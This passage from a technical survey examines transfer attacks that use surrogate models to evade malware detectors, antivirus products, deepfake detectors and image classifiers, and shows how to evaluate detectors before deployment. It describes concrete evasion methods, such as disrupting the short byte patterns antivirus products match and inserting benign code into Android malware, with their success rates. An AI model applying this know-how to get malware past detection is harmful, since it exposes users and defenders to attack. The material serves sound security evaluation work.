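Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features helps an attacker most, since even the attacker in scenario F did most of the damage. But they did not test an attacker who lacked the features, so this is partly conjecture. The small difference between 33% in scenario F and 28% in scenario FTC may also understate the value of full knowledge, because the attacker in FTC used only mimicry. Šrndić and Laskov had no optimal attack on a random forest. With mimicry in both scenarios, the median fell from 42% in F to 28% in FTC.

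The surrogate in scenario F was a poor model of PDFrate. It was 99.5% accurate on files like its own training data, but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training data. It labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files legitimate before the attacker changed them. Attacks on it still worked well, which supports the earlier argument that a surrogate needs a useful gradient more than accurate labels.

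But an attacker with poor data could not tell how well his attack was working. In scenario FC, where he lacked PDFrate's training data, his own random forest gave the finished files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When he had the training data, the medians were 29% and 28%, although his copy of the classifier lacked a third of the features.

### Comparing the two PDF studies

In both studies, the attacker did well without the target's training data. The PDFrate study is stronger evidence about what an outsider can do, because its attacker had not built the target system, did not know a third of its features, took his data from elsewhere and produced working files. The attacker in the 2013 study had the right keywords, data from the same collection as the target's, and the target's own labels.

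The 2013 experiment is more informative about how much an attacker has to change. Its security evaluation curves give the evasion rate for every budget up to 50 keywords. Šrndić and Laskov limited which features the attacker could change but set no overall budget, so their results do not show whether a smaller change would have been enough.

PDFrate was also a convenient target because its designers had documented it openly and the version under attack was never retrained. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that better-known detectors use features that are secret or much harder for an attacker to control.

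### From feature vectors to working files

An attacker trying to evade a malware detector may compute a feature vector that should work, then find that no working file has those features. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android malware, calls this the inverse mapping problem. It doesn't arise with an image classifier whose features are the pixels, because an altered feature vector is also an altered image.

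Let φ(z) be the feature vector of a file z, and let A(z⁰) be all the working files that an attacker can make from the original file z⁰. His feasible set is

{φ(z) : z ∈ A(z⁰) and d(φ(z), φ(z⁰)) ≤ d_max}.

This set is usually much smaller than the set of all vectors within the budget. McFadden and colleagues follow earlier work and set four conditions for the modified files. The attacker must be able to make the changes with the means available, the malware must still do what it did before, the result must look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the changes must survive any preprocessing.

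Features that depend on one another cause much of the difficulty in turning a feature vector into a real file. PDFrate counted the different kinds of characters in the author's name and also recorded its length. For one file, the gradient attack produced a feature vector in which the name had two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, but a length of 0. The name in the actual file had 11 characters. The vector also included a negative file size. Šrndić and Laskov ignored such impossible values and built a file that matched the rest of the vector as closely as they could.

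A small example shows how this can defeat an attack. Suppose a detector's score is

g(x) = 3 − x₁ + 0.8x₂,

where x₁ is the number of digits in the author's name and x₂ is its length. A file without an author scores 3. An attacker who edits only the vector can set x₁ to 5, leave x₂ at 0 and get a score of −2. In a real file, five digits make a name of length 5, and the score is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. He would need 16 digits to get below 0.

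PDFrate's designers simulated an attacker who gave the most important features values typical of legitimate files. The attack did severe damage when applied to feature vectors, but had little effect when Šrndić and Laskov tried it on real files. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and changing those unintentionally altered others.

As a defence, the designers had also proposed adding samples of the simulated attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this stopped the simulated attack on feature vectors, but accuracy against their own mimicry attack remained below 10%. Training on mimicry samples did stop mimicry, so the defence worked only against an attack the designer had anticipated.

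Šrndić and Laskov added content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate reads, so that their own files would keep working. They checked with a separate analysis service that every modified file was still malicious. They admit that anyone who knows about these additions can detect them easily, so a designer could block this method. The designer would then need a new test, because an attacker might find another way to change the same features.

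Some recent tests still change only the feature vectors, not the programs themselves. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest that classified Windows programs by 30 features. Their surrogate, a small neural network trained on the forest's labels, was 74% accurate, compared with 88% for the forest. At the budget where the attack worked best, the share of malware that the forest missed rose from about 11% to 52.5%.

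Alevcan and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the damage because they limited the vectors only by the budget. That would be correct if they had found the worst vector for the target, but they used a surrogate. A better surrogate or a stronger attack might do more damage, even if it were limited to working files.

Their main finding is that a single large step against the surrogate transferred better than ten smaller ones. The forest's highest overall error rate was 52.9% under the single-step attack and 45.2% under the ten-step attack. They think the ten-step attack overfits the surrogate, which would fit the earlier discussion of irregular surrogates. But the ten-step attack also made changes that were about 21% smaller on average, which could explain part of the difference.

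The reported transfer scores are inconclusive. Each score is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the target success rates by these scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, but Alevcan and colleagues say that this rate rises with the budget.

### Surrogates of antivirus products

Commercial antivirus products combine several detection methods, and their makers reveal little about them. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, made an early attempt to copy such products with surrogates. They studied three publicly available malware classifiers and four of the ten leading antivirus products for home users. The attacker could submit files and learn only whether the target classified them as malicious. To reduce the number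 of queries, the attacker used methods such as submitting the files that the surrogate classified with the least certainty.

The best surrogates of the public classifiers agreed with their targets on 97.8% to 99% of files. The best surrogates of the antivirus products reached at least 97% agreement with no more than 4,000 queries. Despite this agreement, files made with one of the better types of surrogate evaded two of the public classifiers only 35% to 70% of the time. With the more effective of two attack methods, files made with most of the surrogates evaded two of the antivirus products more than 40% of the time, but none of the surrogates worked very well against the other two.

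Attacking the targets directly worked better than using surrogates. Rigaki and Garcia still consider surrogates useful to an attacker, because generating malware by repeatedly querying an antivirus product is slow, and an internet-connected product easily detects the attempt.

A surrogate can agree closely with an antivirus product on ordinary files but differ greatly from it on altered ones. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, which is that many of the products' verdicts depend on short, exact patterns in a file. Disrupting such a pattern may cause the product to miss the file, yet hardly affect the output of a surrogate that relies on general features. Adding harmless-looking content may fool the surrogate but leave intact the pattern that the product detects.

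Yang and colleagues trained surrogates to predict both an antivirus product's verdict on a file and which parts of the file the verdict depends on. They covered 11 products and 241,070 files, half of them malicious. For about 93% of the malicious files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. They checked their method of finding these bytes against ClamAV, an open-source product with published detection patterns. In 97.39% of the cases where they could locate the pattern in the file, it overlapped with the bytes they had found.

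The new surrogates agreed with the products on 97.43% of files, about the same as in the earlier study, and identified 85.07% of the decisive regions. Files modified with the help of these predictions evaded detection 83.78% of the time on average. The two studies used different products and attacks, so the improvement over Rigaki and Garcia's results doesn't show precisely how much the extra information helped. But it suggests that agreement on labels is a poor guide to how useful a surrogate is to an attacker.

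Yang and colleagues needed about 67 queries per malicious file to collect this information, or more than 8 million for the whole collection. The surrogates remained useful, with agreement falling by only 1.59% over seven months. The tests covered scans of stored files no larger than 1 MB, so the results do not measure the protection that antivirus products can also provide by monitoring programs as they run.

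### Android detectors with 1,764 pairs of models

McFadden and colleagues carried out the most systematic of these comparisons. They combined seven types of classifier, three feature sets and two training years to get 42 kinds of model. They then paired each kind as surrogate with every kind as target, which gave 1,764 pairs, and repeated the tests with ten random seeds. The surrogate and target always had separate training sets, even when everything else matched. The data came from a collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious.

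The attacker could insert pieces of code from harmless apps into his malware, which adds features without removing the malware's functions. McFadden and colleagues knew in advance how each piece would change the features, so they could simulate the attacks on feature vectors using only changes that an attacker could make to a real app.

They used reinforcement learning to train a policy by attacking the surrogate. The policy was a rule for choosing the next piece of code and deciding when to submit the app to the target. They then compared two ways of using it. In the first, the attacker modified each app until it evaded the surrogate, then sent the finished version to the target. In the second, the attacker applied the policy directly to the target, making up to 20 queries per app and receiving only a label for each.

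| Difference between surrogate and target | Finished samples | Policy with queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Type of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| All of these | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| Average over all 1,764 pairs | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

Training the surrogate on apps from another year did not weaken the attack, but using a different type of classifier or feature set did. The wrong features might weaken a real outsider's attack more, because the three feature sets in this study overlap. In the malware poisoning experiment by Suciu and colleagues described earlier, an attacker who knew only 20% of the features almost always failed.

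The policy had an advantage over the finished samples because it could try again after a failure. It needed about three queries on average to overtake them. With the same 20 queries, an attacker who chose at random which changes to make and when to submit succeeded 59.4% of the time over all pairs, so much of the policy's success came from the available changes and the repeated attempts. Training on the surrogate added about 19 percentage points.

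The choice of test data also affected the results considerably. McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two virus scanners had flagged it. When they required four scanners, the policy's average success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because the clearer labels produced better surrogates. Success also rose as the targets aged, from 70.0% on malware from the training year to 95.4% on malware from three years later.

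These evasion rates cover only malware that every detector caught before the attack. With the two-scanner rule, the detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022 even without deliberate changes, so a designer who looked only at the evasion rates would miss the larger weakness.

### Defences that anticipate the wrong changes

A designer can try to make a surrogate outdated by regularly changing the detector's configuration. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such tested several such defences for Android and Windows. New transfer and query attacks increased the evasion rate by more than 50%, and in some cases the rate exceeded 90%.

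McFadden and colleagues instead trained detectors on the modified apps that their policy produced. The attackers in this part of the study had perfect knowledge of the detector. After 15 rounds of training, the policy's success rate averaged only 9.9%.

They then repeated the training with half of the available code pieces. The policy succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half, but 91.3% when the attacker could use all the pieces. As with PDFrate, the defence depended on the designer anticipating the attacker's changes.

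## How far the verdict depends on the surrogate chosen

If only 7% of the attack samples made on a surrogate get past a classifier, the classifier may be hard to evade or the surrogate may be a poor match for it. A test with one surrogate cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the designer has to repeat the test with other surrogates and see how much the result changes.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of deepfakes, which are pictures of faces that AI has altered or generated. They used each detector as a surrogate against all the others, which gave 3,540 surrogate-target pairs for each of two attacks. The detectors covered every combination of six backbones (the main network architecture), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of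 the training sets contained one type of manipulation each, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all four types.

The attacker started from 2,000 fake images and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods. The other, CW-EOT, averages its objective over small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and added noise, and is designed to push each image past the surrogate's threshold by a set margin. Mamede and colleagues counted only fakes that the target had detected before the attack.

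AutoAttack succeeded 99.78% of the time against the detector it was computed on, and CW-EOT 99.96%. Against the other detectors, their average success rates were 7.21% and 19.52%.

### What the surrogate and the target share

To find out why some pairs did better, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs whose members shared a property to pairs whose members did not, holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

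| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

A designer who ran only AutoAttack would conclude that an attacker gains little from having the target's training data. With CW-EOT, however, having the same training data helps the attacker more than having the same backbone.

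Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone react similarly to small local changes, whereas detectors trained on the same data rely on similar cues even if their architectures differ. Averaging over rotations and shifts probably steers CW-EOT towards cues that do not depend on exact pixel positions, which would fit this explanation. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal representations, so the explanation is untested. They also trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

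No group of detectors was consistently better as a source of attacks. Attacks crafted on transformers, for example, did not transfer significantly better to convolutional networks than attacks in the other direction. The best surrogate depends on the target, so an attacker cannot pick it from a list.

### The average and the best of many

Suppose an attacker has three surrogates and ten malicious samples. Attacks made on the first surrogate succeed against the target for samples 1 and 2, attacks on the second for samples 2, 3 and 4, and attacks on the third for sample 5 only. The average success rate is 20% and the best surrogate reaches 30%, but half of the samples can evade the target if the attacker uses the right surrogate for each.

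Mamede and colleagues call this last measure an oracle evaluation. For each image, it compares the target's scores for all versions made on permitted surrogates and keeps the most successful version. They ran it once with all 59 other detectors as surrogates and once under a strict rule that excluded any surrogate sharing the target's backbone or its complete set of fake training images.

| Surrogates used | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
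|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the 59 others | 7.21% | 19.52% | |
| Best of the 59 for each image | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best under the strict rule for each image | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| The target itself | 99.78% | 99.96% | |

Even the most resistant of the 60 targets missed 63.06% of the fakes when the oracle could use both attacks and all 59 surrogates. The averages did not show this weakness because most surrogates were a poor match for any given target.

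Some of the increase comes from trying many times. If each of 59 attempts had an independent 7.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 99% of images. A maximum over surrogates is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The full oracle chose from 118 versions of each image, and the strict one from 60 or 80, depending on the target's training data.

An attacker who can query the target could match the oracle by submitting the versions one at a time until one passes. With only one attempt, he will usually do much worse. The strict rule also allows surrogates that share the target's pretraining, the shared property that helps CW-EOT most. This is realistic when designers start from public networks, but the 64.48% does not apply to an attacker whose surrogates have nothing in common with the target.

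The detectors were not very good. On a mixture of all four manipulations, they ranked a random fake above a random genuine image only 75.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the detected fakes may have scored close to the threshold, where almost any change could alter the label. Giving the oracle 118 random changes per image instead would show how much of its success depends on the surrogates.

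### Surrogates that differ only by chance

Two surrogates with the same architecture, data and training procedure can still produce different attacks, because training starts from random weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021) measured this effect in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* with 102 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They used two as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. On each surrogate, they made 100 attack samples from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, with the same attack settings.

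The two surrogates led to the same outcome in 80% of cases when any wrong label counted as success, and in 82% when the target had to give the intended label. Most of this agreement came from samples that failed whichever surrogate the attacker used. When Katzir and Elovici left out samples that fooled none of the targets, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. The lower figures exclude some real agreement, since failing with both surrogates is also a consistent result. But they show that an attacker who succeeds with one surrogate could easily have failed with the other.

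The attack used probably exaggerated the variation, because it looks for samples very close to the surrogate's boundary, which leaves little margin for differences between networks.

Testing attacks on a surrogate network similar to the target was also unreliable. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, attack samples made on a convolutional network fooled other convolutional networks 8% of the time on average, but random forests 74% of the time. A sample's success against one kind of target was only weakly correlated with its success against the other (0.24).

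Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat when the attacker cannot risk failure. Their example is someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom a 20% chance of detection is too high. This is reasonable for attackers of that kind, but a spammer loses almost nothing when a message is blocked, so the average success rate matters more to him than certainty about any one message.

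### Tests on commercial vision services

Published experiments usually give the attacker a surrogate from the same research community as the target, with similar data and architecture. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) instead attacked the commercial image recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, using 200 starting images for each of two tasks.

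Success was hard to measure because a service may return several labels for one picture, and may call a baseball "sports" or "sphere". Mao and colleagues matched the labels by hand and ignored those with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for the other two. Averaged over the settings with ResNet surrogates, the share of attack images mislabelled ranged from about 6% (Alibaba) to about 23% (Google). The team warns against ranking the companies this way, because the figures depend on the chosen classes and the manual matching.

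No surrogate architecture was best throughout. Depth had no simple effect, since a 16-layer VGG network made better attacks than versions with 11, 13 or 19 layers, by about 8 percentage points. This qualifies the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use simple surrogates, although Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers and parameters, not by the variability of the loss. Pretraining made the surrogates about 5 percentage points more accurate, but the services then mislabelled objects slightly less often. Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

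In the object-recognition regressions, the choice of attack explained far more of the variation than the surrogate's pretraining, training data or depth. None of these surrogates had much in common with the commercial systems, and when every available surrogate is a poor match, choosing among them may make little difference. That could explain the apparent conflict with the deepfake results.

Some of the errors counted in these success rates may come from general damage to the picture. In a further test, Mao and colleagues added random noise of fixed size, 0.1 up or down on a scale from 0 to 1, and redrew it until the surrogate misclassified the picture, without using the surrogate's gradient. The services mislabelled between 16.5% and 39.1% of these pictures, more than under many of the gradient attacks.

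### Unequal settings

Comparisons between attacks are unreliable for similar reasons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They re-ran the attacks under common settings, mostly with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and pixel changes of up to 16/255. Several newer attacks did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7% over the test systems, while two later attacks of the same type averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the misleading comparisons to studies that left out strong earlier attacks or compared a new attack only with attacks of a weaker type.

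They point out other differences that affect the results:

- **Weights.** A widely used software library has released new pretrained weights for the ResNet networks, and these are more robust than the old ones.
- **File format.** Some researchers test attack images as decimal numbers. A real attacker usually has to save an image file, which rounds the pixel values and can weaken the attack.
- **Computing cost.** Many recent attacks compute gradients on several altered copies of each image, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation.

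The benchmark's averages are also inflated because they include the surrogate itself, where success is close to 100%. Without it, the average for the basic iterative attack falls from 27.7% to 21.7%. The averages also count images that the target would have mislabelled without an attack. One adversarially trained target was wrong on at least 38% of images under every attack that accepted any wrong label, including the weakest, so the attacks probably didn't cause much of that error.

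The budget and the surrogate can change the result together. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that a plain gradient attack with changes of up to 16/255 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With an adversarially trained transformer as the surrogate, the same attack fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. A designer could have called these networks secure or insecure depending only on the choice of surrogate.

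The paper attributes some of the success at 16/255 to general distortion and recommends a limit of 4/255. At that limit, the success rate of the strongest attack on the ResNet-50 fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. The smaller limit makes sense for studying what models have in common. In a security evaluation, though, the limit should reflect what a real attacker can do, since an attacker does not care whether the target fails because of a shared weakness or because the image is badly distorted.

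### Choosing a surrogate without the target

The same paper proposes choosing a surrogate that is sensitive to relatively few pixels, which can be done without access to the target. For each pixel value, the evaluator checks whether the gradient exceeds a small threshold. In adversarially trained networks, the sensitive pixels lie mostly on the object in the picture, whereas in ordinary networks they are scattered across the whole picture. If the surrogate is an ordinary network, much of the attack's perturbation may therefore fall on pixels that do not affect the target's output.

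The main evidence comes from purifiers, which process an image to remove adversarial changes before a classifier sees it. Attacks computed through DDIM, a fast diffusion model that adds noise to an image and reconstructs it, succeeded against five other diffusion purifiers 72.6% of the time on average. Attacks computed through a simple averaging filter succeeded 16.7% of the time. But DDIM resembles those five targets more closely than the filter does, so either this similarity or the number of sensitive pixels could explain the difference. Every system also used the same classifier behind the purifier, which gave the attacker information that an outsider would often lack.

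*Shared Vulnerabilities* compares adversarially trained surrogates mainly with ordinary ones. Among defended models, how robust the surrogate is may matter less, since *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no correlation between robustness and transfer in the small test described earlier.

An evaluator who can use several surrogates can also choose them as a group. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) adds surrogates one at a time, each time picking the model whose gradients differ most from those of the models already chosen. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends including at least one surrogate very similar to the target and at least one very different from it. It measures similarity with CKA, which compares how two networks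 represent the same inputs. Computing CKA requires access to the target, so this method suits a designer better than an outsider. The deepfake results support using both kinds of surrogate, since close matches revealed most of the weaknesses and more distant ones showed what an attacker might achieve without the target's backbone or full training data.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An oracle evaluation makes a separate attack sample on each surrogate. An ensemble attack makes one sample against all of them together, so the attacker does not need the target's feedback to choose between versions. With T surrogates and scores ĝᵢ, he solves

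minimise (1/T) Σ ĝᵢ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

If the surrogates' scores are on different scales, the surrogate with the largest scores can dominate the sum, so attackers can average the predicted probabilities or the losses instead. Either way, averaging tends to cancel the quirks of individual surrogates.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a standard attack with momentum fooled four transformer targets 22.8% of the time on average when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate, and 54.4% of the time with four convolutional surrogates weighted equally. Three more elaborate ways of weighting the surrogates gave between 54.1% and 55.3%, and a fourth gave only 39.7%, although Wang and colleagues state that such methods outperform equal weights. A stronger attack can help more than extra surrogates. The best single-surrogate attack in the benchmark, which computes gradients under many random changes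 to the image, fooled the same transformers 94.8% of the time using ResNet-50 alone.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates to craft attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label, with changes of up to 8/255. The success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With only a few surrogates, the results varied widely depending on which ones the team picked.

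As Liu and colleagues added models to the ensemble, the gradients of ordinary networks increasingly cancelled one another, until their average was close to zero and a simple attack stopped making progress. They avoided this with a method that rewards agreement between the gradients. A method of the same kind reached only 39.7% on the transformers in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so a technique that helps with dozens of surrogates may not help with four.

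Larger ensembles need more computing resources, but the attacker does not have to use every surrogate at every step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) varies which surrogates the attack uses from step to step. In one comparison, using three of four surrogates at a time matched the full ensemble's average success rate of 45.2% and reduced memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 gigabytes. A fixed set of three reached 40.6%.

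### How close the maximum comes to the white-box result

Adding a surrogate can raise the per-sample maximum but cannot lower it. The earlier proof shows that this maximum cannot exceed the success rate of an attacker who finds the best sample for the target itself. In the deepfake study, the maximum was 96.37% when the pool contained near copies of the target, close to that attacker's rate of almost 100%. Under the strict rule, every surrogate's attack failed on about a third of the fakes that the target had originally detected.

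These detectors had no defence, and the white-box attacks defeated them almost completely. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports less favourable results for attackers when the classifiers are adversarially trained. It tested four such classifiers against one another with changes of up to 4/255, using a plain gradient attack and a specialised transfer attack. The table compares the plain attack on the target itself with the best result from using any of the other three as a surrogate.

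| Target | White-box attack | Best surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 2.2% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 13.8% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 5.4% |

Attacks built on the surrogates succeeded at most a third as often as white-box attacks. The paper argues that breaching one defence can leave others of the same kind vulnerable, but its results support this better for purifiers than for these classifiers.

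The two studies are not directly comparable. The table shows the best of only three surrogates for each target, not for each image. A larger pool and an oracle evaluation, which picks the best surrogate for each image, would narrow the gap between the surrogate and white-box attacks. But the white-box attack took only ten steps, so a more thorough search might widen it again. Mamede and colleagues leave defended detectors to future work. Until someone runs the oracle evaluation on those detectors, a designer has little basis for substituting the maximum over surrogates for the white-box test.

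## Running the evaluation before deployment and judging its result

A complete evaluation includes both attacks with perfect knowledge and attacks with surrogates. In the following example, where all the numbers are invented, a company must choose between two detectors of malicious documents, A and B.

### Two detectors and three attackers

The company first specifies the attacker. He wants as many malicious documents as possible to get through. He knows which keywords the detectors count, and he can add up to 20 keywords to a document but cannot remove any. The company simulates him with three levels of knowledge:

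- **Perfect knowledge.** He has the trained detector.
- **One surrogate.** He trains one model on documents of his own.
- **Worst of five surrogates.** He makes a version of each document on each of five models and succeeds if any version passes, as in the oracle evaluation of deepfake detectors.

The company has 12,000 labelled documents. It trains both detectors on the same 6,000 and the surrogates on another 3,000. It uses 1,000 legitimate documents to set the thresholds at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and keeps 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 malicious ones for the test. Without an attack, each detector raises 10 false alarms and misses 50 malicious documents, so both are 97% accurate.

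The surrogates are a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, a logistic regression and two neural networks. They learn from true labels, so the attacker makes no queries during training. Before seeing any results, the company chooses logistic regression as the surrogate for the single-surrogate test. The table gives the evasion rates.

| Detector | Attacker | 0 keywords added | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
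| A | Perfect knowledge | 5% | 30% | 62% | 90% |
| A | One surrogate | 5% | 25% | 54% | 82% |
| A | Worst of five surrogates | 5% | 28% | 58% | 87% |
| B | Perfect knowledge | 5% | 30% | 62% | 90% |
| B | One surrogate | 5% | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| B | Worst of five surrogates | 5% | 16% | 36% | 61% |

Keeping detector A secret would do little to protect the company, because an outsider with 3,000 documents does almost as well as someone with a stolen copy. A copy of detector B would help an attacker much more. An attacker who adds 10 keywords evades detector B 62% of the time with a copy, 36% with five surrogates and 14% with one.

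If the detectors cost the same, the company should choose B, which does as well as A against the best-informed attacker and better against the others. But it can't assume that outsiders will evade B only 36% of the time. The rate more than doubled when the attacker had five surrogates instead of one, and a sixth might raise it again. The company should add surrogates that use B's learning algorithm. If B then loses its apparent advantage over A, that advantage came from a poor choice of surrogates.

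With 1,000 malicious documents, a measured rate of 36% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two rates may be due to chance. The results of the attacks on A with perfect knowledge and with five surrogates differ by only 4 points, but both attacks start from the same documents, so the company can compare them one document at a time. If the attack with perfect knowledge succeeds on 40 documents where the attack with surrogates fails, and the reverse never happens, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

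### When the surrogate attack does better

Suppose the company's first perfect-knowledge attack on B had gotten only 210 of the 1,000 documents through with 10 added keywords, while attacks using the five surrogates got 360 through. The earlier proof implies that the perfect-knowledge search must have missed successful samples.

The company should fix the search before comparing the detectors. It can allow more steps, try another objective, or start the search from the documents that the surrogates produced. Starting from those documents guarantees a result at least as good as the best of them, provided the search keeps the best document it has evaluated. Until the search is fixed, the company should count every document that either attack got through.

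The same problem can occur even when the totals look right, so the company should also check for documents that only the surrogate attacks got through. Suppose the repaired attack gets 620 documents through, but these don't include 15 of the 360 that the surrogate attacks got through. The perfect-knowledge rate is higher, as it should be, but the search has still missed at least 15 successful samples.

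### Pitfalls in tests with limited knowledge

A weak attack can make the detector look more secure in the surrogate results than it is. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see. They re-ran some of the attacks to find out how much the results depended on how researchers had tested them.

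Many evaluations stop every attack after the same number of steps, usually ten if any wrong label counts as success. When Suya and colleagues let attacks aimed at one particular label run longer, the success rate of one of them, MIDI-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. With equal numbers of steps, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than another attack, SMI-FGSM, but it ran almost twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks by running time and continuing until the success rate levels off.

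Stopping an attack as soon as it fools the surrogate is also a mistake. In their tests, attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising after that. The attacker's loss on the surrogate is an unreliable guide to when to stop, too. Against one adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps even though this loss kept improving.

An evaluator can see how the target responds after each step of the attack, but using those responses to pick the best step gives the simulated attacker feedback he is not supposed to have. It is fairer to choose the number of steps by testing samples made against one surrogate on another, which an outsider could also do.

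Another pitfall is comparing attackers with different resources. An earlier paper had reported that ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogates to guide its queries, needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version first tried samples made on the surrogates, then sent queries only for the images on which those samples failed.

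| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying surrogate samples | Yes | 100% | 117 |

An evaluator who had tested only ODS-RGF would have thought that the attacker needed about ten times as many queries as he really did.

More information doesn't always lead to a better attack. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the target's confidence in its top label, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. An evaluator should therefore also run attacks designed for less informed attackers, and count their successes.

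It is hard to tell from an easy test which attack is best. Suya and colleagues found that almost every attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against ordinary networks with a budget of 16/255. When they halved the budget, some success rates fell below 60%, and against an adversarially trained network the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. For the same reason, the company in the example should not test only at 20 keywords, where all three attackers defeat detector A.

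The survey found little research on attackers who have plenty of data from a distribution that overlaps the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case. Their experiments covered only image classifiers, and they acknowledge there is little evidence about how well such results carry over to malware detectors.

### Why the choice of attacker can matter

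The company's choice between A and B was easy because B was never worse. Choosing between B and a hardened version of it could depend on which attackers the company faces. Suppose hardening reduced evasion by attackers with perfect knowledge who add 10 keywords from 62% to 40%, but increased the share of unaltered malicious documents that B misses from 5% to 9%.

Let q be the share of malicious documents that come from attackers with perfect knowledge, and assume that the rest are unaltered. The original detector misses 5(1 − q) + 62q percent of malicious documents, and the hardened one misses 9(1 − q) + 40q percent. Hardening therefore reduces the number of misses only if q exceeds 4/26, or about 15%. If each document from an attacker with perfect knowledge does ten times as much damage as an unaltered one, hardening reduces total damage once q exceeds about 1.8%.

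People who would base the decision on the worst case doubt that anyone can estimate q. It may be close to zero until the detector leaks and then rise quickly, because one person with a copy can share or sell it. PDFrate's designers published most of what an attacker needed, and outsiders can copy some models by querying them. Testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge also spares the designer from guessing which surrogate data and classifiers an attacker would use.

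Their opponents answer that such attackers are rare and that defending against them can reduce accuracy and cost money every day. The best-known statement of this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by a team from universities and companies including Meta and Norton.

### What is known about real attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small number of the others and found tricks that took little effort and had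 been known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The 9,000 samples were close to the detector's decision boundary, so they would not include pages that the detector confidently labelled legitimate. An attacker who devoted all his resources to lowering the score might produce such a page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, but say that they cannot yet prove it.

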